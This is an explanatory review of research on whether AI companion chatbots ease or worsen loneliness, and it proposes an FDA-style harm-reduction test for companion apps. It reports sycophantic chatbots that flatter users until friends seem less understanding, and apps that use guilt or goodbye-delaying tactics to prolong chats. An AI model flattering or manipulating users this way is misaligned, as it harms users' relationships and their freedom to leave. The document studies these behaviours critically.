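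The trials with older adults are too small to show whether AI companions reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, combines three randomised trials with 95 people in the AI groups and 95 in the comparison groups. Average loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower in the AI groups, which would be a considerable benefit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher, so the true effect could be a very large fall or a large rise. The three trials' results also differed far more than chance would explain.

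Studies of voice assistants have more favourable results but weaker designs. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone and had chronic pain. They were in two groups, both of which talked to a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly in the group with more elaborate routines. Since everyone used the assistant, we can't tell from the study how the participants would have felt without it. The same review describes a survey of 291 older people living alone in which frequent users of a smart speaker became less lonely over two months, but the participants chose how much to use it.

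Reviewers have had little evidence to assess. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* includes only one study of AI other than robots, in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using Amazon's Alexa. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* is more hopeful, particularly about social robots, but calls for larger samples and longer trials. Its evidence includes the small trial of Sony's robot dog and a before-and-after study of 20 people in Taiwan, so some of it may have little relevance to chatbots.

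Companies that sell AI companions have a financial interest in the results. In 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging announced that ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, had reduced loneliness by 95% among older people who received one. The office ran the programme with Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, and reported the figure without a comparison group. People who agree to live with a talking robot, and keep it long enough to answer a survey, are likely to be those who enjoy its company.

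## Do regular users of AI spend less time with people?

Trials that give people a chatbot usually recruit volunteers who might never have chosen one, and most trials end within a month. If AI takes time or attention away from other people, the effect should be easier to find among regular users, who have already made it part of their lives. Researchers have followed regular users for up to a year, and one team paid users to stop.

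One-time surveys have conflicting results. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,300 German adults. Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life or current events were lonelier and more isolated than those who did not, especially among men and young people. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that, in a survey of older people in Guangzhou, those who used AI for company were less lonely.

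Neither survey can show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people choose chatbots. Asking users directly doesn't solve the problem. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* linked young people's loneliness to their sense that AI had replaced offline contact, but lonely people may be quicker to blame an app for friendships that faded for other reasons.

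Long-term trends don't help either, because people were already talking less before chatbots became popular. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes psychologist Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% in total. Typed messages probably replaced some of those words.

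### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year to try to establish whether social chatbot use or loneliness came first. Of these adults, 979 completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% of participants were using chatbots socially at each survey, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as chatting for company.

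In simplified form, this kind of analysis estimates two equations:

isolation now = a × isolation four months ago + b × chatbot use four months ago

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use four months ago + d × isolation four months ago

The terms a and c account for people's tendency to stay as they are. If b is positive, people who used chatbots more became more isolated than their earlier isolation would predict. If d is positive, more isolated people went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn measured isolation in two ways and got different results.

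| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes, isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, people who used chatbots more felt more isolated |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant effect |

Lonely people therefore seem to turn to chatbots, whichever measure researchers use. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier depends on a single survey question. Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting would hardly change it. But answers to a single question also vary more at random than scores on a longer scale, and the analyses were exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

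Knowing the order of events doesn't rule out a shared cause either. Folk and Dunn asked about moves, break-ups, new relationships and new children, and did not find that these events led people to use chatbots more. Slower changes, such as friends drifting away, could still lead people both to use chatbots more and to feel more isolated.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, found that students who felt more supported by AI were slightly less lonely at the next survey. But they were also more anxious about social situations, and anxious students later became lonelier. The study measured how supported students felt, which may depend more on their outlook than on how much they used a chatbot.

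### Character.AI users over a year

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chat transcripts. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats centred on emotional or social support.

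Heavy users with few friends and relatives to confide in had lower well-being, especially if they came to the app for company. Users who were more willing to share sensitive information also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. The researchers suspect that chatbots do harm because they can't confide in return and may respond badly to serious problems. But people in distress have more to confide, so the link could exist even if the chats did no harm.

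The same laboratory surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Zhang and colleagues measured how much chatting had become part of people's daily lives, how much they used chatbots for company and how much they confided in them. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described a relationship based on companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company a year later, so some users seem to start using chatbots for company without having intended to.

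Heavier use at the second survey went with less time spent with other people in person and with lower well-being. These links were weak. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that could run through lost contact:

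0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of well-being

The total link between intensity of use and well-being was about 0.08 standard deviations, so lower in-person contact accounts for little more than a quarter of it. The claim in the paper's abstract that lower contact "mainly explained" the links overstates this result. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use.

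The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey. Suppose 50 heavy users and 50 light users answer that survey, and 30 of the heavy users and 20 of the light users see little of other people. Those numbers could have come about in two different ways.

| History | Group | Saw little of others a year earlier | See little of others now |
|---|---|---|---|
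| Chatbots displaced contact | Heavy users | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Chatbots displaced contact | Light users | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Isolated people took up chatbots | Heavy users | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Isolated people took up chatbots | Light users | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The two histories produce the same numbers for the present, so only the numbers from a year earlier can distinguish them. Even these could mislead if something else in users' lives changed during the year. Statistical mediation doesn't solve the problem, because researchers choose the direction of the effect before they fit the model. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same point about studies that measure everything at once.

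Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of their measurements mattered. They estimated each person's use between the surveys by combining the first and last answers. Use was still associated with lower well-being, but the association weakened as they gave the first answers more weight. This could mean that chatbots have a short-lived effect, or that people whose well-being had recently fallen were using them more.

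The study also lost 63% of its participants, which adds further uncertainty, although more than half of the original sample had left the survey website and could not be invited back. People who had used chatbots most intensively, and those with higher well-being, were less likely to return. Some heavy users in the Stanford research were proud of their use or found it meaningful, and their well-being was high. If such people dropped out, the follow-up would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it depends on assumptions about why people left.

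### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and examined what they wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users with other Reddit users on earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. This gave them 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and 6,770 who posted in forums about films or cute animals. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the groups changed.

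A program trained on posts from a forum for lonely people estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness. Relative to both comparison groups, Replika users' posts expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts, and contained more language about relationships with other people. Yuan and colleagues report the gap in loneliness as 106% and 63%, depending on the comparison group, but the difference-in-differences estimates were only 0.58 and 0.44, apparently in percentage points. The gap seems to have arisen mainly because lonely language became less common in the comparison groups, while it hardly changed among Replika users.

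Posts are an imperfect record of feelings. Someone who joins a Replika forum may explain that they tried the app because they were lonely, which would raise the count even if they felt no lonelier than before. This resembles the reporting effect in crime statistics. A person's first post may also come months after they began using Replika. The data cover 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play, and some people may have joined because they were upset about it.

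### Giving up AI for two weeks

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT records for messages sent from other devices. Because the one-day group also had to give up AI assistants, its members were less likely to guess they were the comparison group.

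About 84% of these people used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how the 14-day group changed relative to the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
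| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

A fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Few individuals would notice such a change, but it could matter across a population. Suppose one in six users counts as lonely and loneliness scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score fell by this much, the share of lonely users would drop from 16.7% to 14.3%, or about 24 fewer per 1,000.

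The gap in daily time spent socialising also grew over the two weeks. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI. About 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% described seeking more contact in general. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Contact after one week predicted loneliness at the end, which is consistent with displacement. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to see more of others.

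Most participants had not turned to AI for company. If it made some of them lonelier, an estimate of the net effect should count them as newcomers who were harmed, but studies of companion apps would miss them. The large French trial also suggests that AI can increase loneliness, since people asked to add a daily personal conversation with AI became lonelier.

Several features of the study limit how far the result applies. Participants had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depended on it most. They knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable. The two-week group also received an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. The extra money apparently didn't make them happier, because the study found no significant change in emotional state or wider well-being.

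Drop-out was also uneven, with about 86% of the 14-day group completing the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. By a rough calculation, the difference in loneliness would disappear if the 82 people who left the one-day group had become about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That is four times the estimated effect, so drop-out alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for drop-out. Almost a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group did not fully comply, so the estimate may be smaller than the effect of complete abstention.

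Two weeks after the study ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members said they were using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no clear difference. They may have kept up the contacts they had made, or the people who answered this last survey may have been those who benefited most.

Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the fall did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Long-standing users may have stopped asking other people for help, in which case a short trial with new users would miss much of the displacement. Giving up an AI companion could have a different effect, because someone who relies on one for conversation would lose that company at once. Less screen time, which about 9% of participants mentioned, may also explain part of the benefit.

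### Flattering AI and satisfaction with other people

AI could also affect relationships by changing what people expect from one another, even if they spend just as much time together. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed users' views, with a neutral one that presented several perspectives.

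In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make the other person understand, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. If they act on that feeling, a conversation with AI could replace one with a friend.

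A second experiment assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering AI felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. They did not spend less time with others, but their average satisfaction with their social lives was 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral AI.

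This suggests that the harm began when people compared their friends with the AI. An AI that always agrees can make friends seem less understanding, even if the friends haven't changed. Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether it might instead turn people against those they had quarrelled with, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more.

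The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues measured expected effort after one conversation, not over three weeks, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The conversations were also about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement is most likely to do harm. But the AI kept no memory between sessions, and a commercial companion that remembers its user might have a stronger effect.

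Users may still prefer a flattering AI. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Conversations with AI left people in the French trial lonelier, but according to Fortune, they thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human. How much people enjoy a companion is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps their relationships.

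### How AI might help people see more of others

The case for augmentation is that AI helps people start or improve relationships with other people. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026), who asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the AI's encouragement did not make the real conversation seem worse by comparison.

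People who use companions describe similar benefits. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out. He had therefore rehearsed what to say with a fictional character who resembled her. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users described relief from loneliness and anxiety, and some said the chatbot had helped them change their behaviour. But about a third of the users in that study also reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. Such shame could keep people from talking to friends about an important part of their lives.

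Some users treat a companion as a stopgap. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that teenagers often moved away from Character.AI once they began having new social interactions. Less contact with people may therefore lead to more use of the app, which would help explain the link that Zhang and colleagues found. Some heavy use may also end without intervention. But people who write about quitting are not typical users, and many of these teenagers said they regretted how much time they had spent on the app.

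The abstention experiment gives little support for another possibility, that AI frees time for friends by helping people finish work sooner. If it did, those who gave up AI should have worked longer or socialised less, and they did neither. However, they may have put off difficult tasks for the two weeks, which people can't do indefinitely.

### Who gains and who loses

People with few social ties have the most to gain from artificial company and the least human contact to lose. In the Guangzhou survey, the link between using AI for company and being less lonely was strongest among those with the weakest human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. These results fit the social compensation pattern that researchers looked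 for in early studies of the internet.

In the Stanford research, by contrast, heavy use of Character.AI went with lower well-being among people with small social networks. The results may differ partly because the Guangzhou survey compared people who used AI for company with people who did not, while the Stanford study compared heavier users with lighter ones. A little AI company could help isolated people even if heavy use harms them. Within the Guangzhou sample, users who felt more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, which fits this explanation. But loneliness could also cause dependence, since people with nobody else have more reason to rely on a chatbot.

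Age may matter as well, since a student has more social contact to lose to a chatbot than an older person who lives alone. The German survey found stronger links among young people, which is consistent with this, but it did not test this explanation.

Experiments give less support to the idea that the harm falls mainly on isolated people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of a flattering AI did not depend on how strong participants' social networks were. But their sample was chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and it probably included few severely isolated people.

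Dunn considers the effect of chatbots on severely lonely people an urgent open question. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else, but are a poor replacement for a meal. To answer this question, researchers would have to randomly assign isolated companion users to stop or continue, and measure their contact with other people before, during and after the trial. The trial would need safeguards, because some participants might lose their only company.

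## What would an AI companion have to show to count as harm reduction?

A company can sell an AI companion without running any trial. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new vape has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The test comes from a 2009 law, which the FDA extended to vapes in 2016. The test offers a model for companions because it requires weighing the people a product helps against the people it harms.

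### How the FDA applies its test

FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* explains that the "safe and effective" standard for medicines does not apply to tobacco. The FDA instead considers the whole population, including people who have never smoked. It must judge whether the product makes current users more or less likely to stop, and non-users more or less likely to start. These groups correspond to the switchers and newcomers in the net effect. The company must show a net benefit. If it doesn't, the FDA must refuse to authorize the product, even if nobody has shown a net harm.

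The test covers only new products. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a tobacco product is new if it was not on the market by 15 February 2007 or if its maker has changed it since. Older cigarette brands need no authorisation, so the substitute has to meet a requirement that they do not.

The decision to authorise Juul's tobacco and menthol vapes in July 2025 shows the steps in assessing harm reduction. FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025) first compares the harm to each user from vaping and smoking. The estimated extra cancer risk from the vapour was less than 5% of the risk from cigarettes. When smokers switched to the vapes for six days, toxic substances in their blood and urine fell about as much as in smokers who stopped.

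The next step is to estimate how many smokers would switch. In an online randomised trial, about 18% of those who used the tobacco-flavoured version switched completely. Juul also followed adult users for two years, with an estimated switching rate of 38% to 52%, compared with 5% to 6% for people who quit without help. That comparison is biased in Juul's favour, because its buyers were probably keener to switch than most smokers, and the figure for unaided quitting comes from other studies.

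The last step is to weigh newcomers against switchers. Menthol attracts more teenagers than tobacco flavour does, so the FDA required evidence that it also helped more adults. Menthol users were 11% to 15% more likely to switch than tobacco-flavour users. The FDA judged that enough, provided that Juul restricted its marketing.

A month later, the FDA (2025) refused to authorise the blu Disposable, a tobacco-flavoured vape. The agency's main stated reason was dual use. The company's evidence suggested that smokers would use the vape as well as cigarettes, which could expose them to more toxic substances than smoking alone.

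The required benefit rises with the risk to young people. FDA's *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications* (2026), a draft guidance document, ranks fruit and sweet flavours highest for risk and suggests that coffee or spice flavours might need only a small added benefit. A company can also lower the risk. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the first vapes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, made by Glas. Buyers must prove their age with official ID and pair the vape with a phone, which randomly checks who is using it.

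According to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), smokers who used Glas's mango and blueberry flavours were not significantly more likely to switch than those who used a tobacco flavour. The FDA did not require them to be, because the device's lock made use by young people unlikely. The decision depends heavily on that lock. The FDA's published memo is six pages long, compared with more than 90 for Juul.

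The FDA's standard of evidence is also in legal doubt. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, overturned several of the agency's refusals in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) because the FDA had adopted its comparison between flavours without public consultation. New enforcement guidelines have also opened the way for more unauthorised products, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Paediatricians and parents have sued over the guidelines, Law360 reports in *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.

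### Controls on opioid treatment

The tobacco test is mostly used to decide whether a product may go on sale. Once a vape is on sale, nobody checks whether the buyer smokes, how much they use or whether it works. Methadone programmes control who gets the drug and how much they take, and they check whether it works.

Under US federal rules revised in 2024, only certified clinics can dispense methadone for opioid dependence. A doctor must first diagnose the dependence, and the first day's dose is normally no more than 50 mg. In the first two weeks, a clinic may let a patient take home up to seven days' supply. The limit rises to 14 days' supply from day 15 and 28 from day 31, if staff judge it safe. Clinics also test each patient for drugs at least eight times a year. Buprenorphine is less dangerous, so ordinary doctors can prescribe it, often combined with naloxone, a drug that makes injecting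 it unpleasant.

These controls can change the net effect of the same drug. John Strang and colleagues found in 2010 that methadone deaths in England and Scotland fell to about a quarter of their earlier rate, relative to the amount prescribed, as pharmacists began watching patients take their doses. Other changes in treatment over those years may have contributed.

A companion could reach people in a similar way. A doctor, care home or university could offer it to people who are isolated and ask after a month whether they are spending time with anyone. Few people who were not already lonely would join such a programme, but it would miss people who never seek help.

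### The same test for a companion app

The FDA prefers smokers to switch completely, but that part of the tobacco test does not apply to AI companions, because a companion that replaced a user's friends would be a failure. Someone who sees friends and also chats with an app may be doing well. The equivalent of the blu Disposable's dual user, who both smokes and vapes, is a person who chats every day and stays just as lonely.

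Companions also lack a quick marker of harm. Six days were enough to show that Juul exposed smokers to fewer toxic substances than cigarettes did. The quickest measure for a companion is loneliness just after a chat. It falls, but most longer trials find no lasting benefit, so a company needs evidence collected over months.

| Question | Comparison | What to measure | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
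| Who would use it, and how many are isolated? | Random sample of the population | Loneliness, number of close contacts, age | At launch, then yearly |
| What would users otherwise do? | People assigned to wait for the app | Time diaries | First month |
| Are isolated users less lonely? | People who wait, and people given a plain assistant | A full loneliness scale, not taken straight after a chat | Six months, with a final survey at 12 |
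| Do users see less of other people? | The same two groups | Diaries, and call and message logs with consent | Six months, with a final survey at 12 |
| What happens to minors? | Teenagers whose apps did not change their age limits | Time with friends, loneliness, self-harm, sexual messages | A year before and after a change |

Smoking trials usually count people as having quit after six months, whereas most trials of companions have lasted four weeks or less. A trial would need to compare the companion with a waiting list, to show what happens without the app, and with a plain assistant. The second comparison follows the FDA's reasoning about flavours, because a companion that flirts or professes affection should do more good than a chatbot that doesn't. Kirk and colleagues came close to this comparison when they gave people warm or cold versions of one AI, and warmth made almost no difference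 to social health after a month.

A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 2,100 if a quarter dropped out, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 standard deviation change in loneliness. That is feasible, since the French trial of daily AI conversations had more than 12,000 participants. But if only one user in six is isolated, a general sample would need six times as many people to detect an effect that size among isolated users alone. Recruiting isolated users directly would be cheaper.

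Whether an app reduces loneliness overall could depend on the share of its users who are isolated. Suppose it lowers loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations among isolated users and raises it by 0.1 among everyone else, because it takes up time they would have spent with friends. Average loneliness would then fall only if more than a quarter of users were isolated.

| Share of users who are isolated | Average change in loneliness (standard deviations) |
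|---|---|
| 10% | +0.06 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.10 |

The same app would count as harm reduction if a charity gave it to people who live alone, but not if a company advertised it to students. An average effect for "AI companions" is therefore of little use unless researchers also report who the users are.

Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning teenagers to a romantic chatbot, but Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 offers a natural experiment. Researchers could compare its teenage users with those of apps that made no change. They would need to ask about every app the teenagers use, because many may have moved elsewhere, as pornography viewers did when states introduced age checks.

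A company that claimed to reduce sexual exploitation would need a far larger study, because so few people pay for sex.

### What the rules require in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Tell all users that they are talking to an AI, at the start and every three hours; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
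| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for handling suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; prevent sexually explicit images for minors |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Seven companies must explain how they test for harm to children and make money from engagement |
| Chinese measures on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Remind users to pause after two hours; do not obstruct users who want to leave; obtain a guardian's consent for minors |
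| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025; disclosure duty since August 2026 | Do not use manipulation that causes significant harm; tell people that they are talking to an AI |

None of these measures requires a company to show that its companion does any good. They deal mainly with disclosure, emergencies and children.

California comes closest to collecting data on outcomes. From July 2027, state law will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though that number could rise because detection has improved. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have barred companions for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. That bill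 would have moved part of the burden of proof to the makers.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It gathers information but sets no standard for the products. The Chinese draft would bar companies from designing a service to replace social contact. It would also require a security assessment, which concerns risks, once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

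The FDA can refuse a vape for lack of evidence, whereas European regulators have to establish that a company broke a rule. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 under privacy law, partly because the company had no effective age checks, and its decision did not depend on whether Replika made users lonelier.

Advertising law applies more directly to claims of benefit. US companies must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, and the Federal Trade Commission generally expects controlled trials for health claims. A company that advertises that its companion reduces loneliness could therefore need evidence, while one that sells the same app as entertainment would not.

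### Design choices that could change the net effect

Laws already set a crude session limit by requiring a reminder after three hours, but it will reach few people. In Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, though users of dedicated companion apps may chat for much longer. Telling users that the chatbot is an AI is also unlikely to change much, because participants in the single-chat experiments felt less lonely even when they knew.

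A firm daily cap might do more, but the evidence for this comes from social media. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked 143 students either to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day or to carry on as usual. After three weeks, the group with limits was less lonely and less depressed than the other group. However, the students knew which group they were in, and people use social media partly to reach friends. The evidence for AI is weaker still, because the heavy users who ended up lonelier had chosen how long to chat, and giving up AI helped lighter users about as much as heavier ones.

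Prompts that encourage users to connect with other people have better support, from an experiment in which Maheshka, Folk and Dunn had people rehearse a difficult conversation with an AI. A companion could offer this kind of rehearsal whenever a user mentions a friend or a quarrel. No trial has yet tested whether such prompts work in a companion app over several months, and users might ignore them or find them irritating.

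The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are direct evidence that tactics to delay goodbyes prolong chats. Removing the tactics should shorten conversations, though nobody has shown that it would make users less lonely. They are not essential to the product, because the researchers found none in Flourish's replies, one of the six apps they examined.

Making chatbots less flattering is the change with the clearest evidence on relationships, which comes from the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But many users prefer a flattering AI, so a company that made its chatbot less flattering could lose customers to one that did not. This is an argument for a rule that covers all companies.

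### The makers' case against a test

Vape makers have already objected to the cost of regulatory approval. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a system so slow and expensive that it keeps safer products from smokers. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but Juul waited almost five years, was refused once along the way, and submitted research on about 50,000 people. Altria, a tobacco company whose subsidiaries are suing the FDA over delays, asked for a simpler application as early as 2019 (Altria, 2026). Few start-ups could afford such a process, so a similar test for companions might leave the market to the largest technology companies.

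Software updates make the problem worse. Under the tobacco law, any change to a product makes it a new one, and a companion's maker may change the underlying model several times a year. The version tested in a six-month trial might no longer exist by the time the trial ended. Regulators could instead test features that last longer than any one model, such as romantic role-play, memory or a daily cap.

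A strict test can also displace harm. According to the FDA's account in the Fifth Circuit ruling, teenagers moved to disposable vapes in the same flavours after the agency cracked down on flavoured cartridges. People who are refused a companion app could instead run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, with no crisis referrals or age checks.

The argument from adult choice is that adults may spend their evenings as they like. Sellers don't have to prove that novels or television reduce loneliness, and a companion does not poison its user as a cigarette does. This is a good reason not to ban companions for adults on the present evidence. The argument is weaker when an app uses guilt to stop people from leaving, because that interferes with their choice, and it does not apply to children.

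The last argument is that comfort has value even if it fades. The tobacco test may give comfort no weight, since Lindblom (2020) argues in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"* that the test counts only net effects on health, which would leave out pleasure. A test for companions should count an hour of relief, but it should also count how the companion affects the rest of the user's day.

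In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, each chat lowered momentary loneliness by about 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose daily use also raised a person's general loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as loneliness fell when regular users gave up AI for two weeks. If the two scales are comparable, which is a rough assumption, the relief from one chat a day would have to last more than eight of a person's 16 waking hours to outweigh that rise. If the app caused no lasting rise, all of the relief would be a gain.

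This suggests a lighter test than the FDA's for sales to adults. A company would have to show, in a trial of roughly the size described above, that its companion does not leave people lonelier or reduce their contact with others. It would need evidence of benefit only if it claimed one or wanted a health service to pay for the app. New York State's figure for the ElliQ robot would not qualify.
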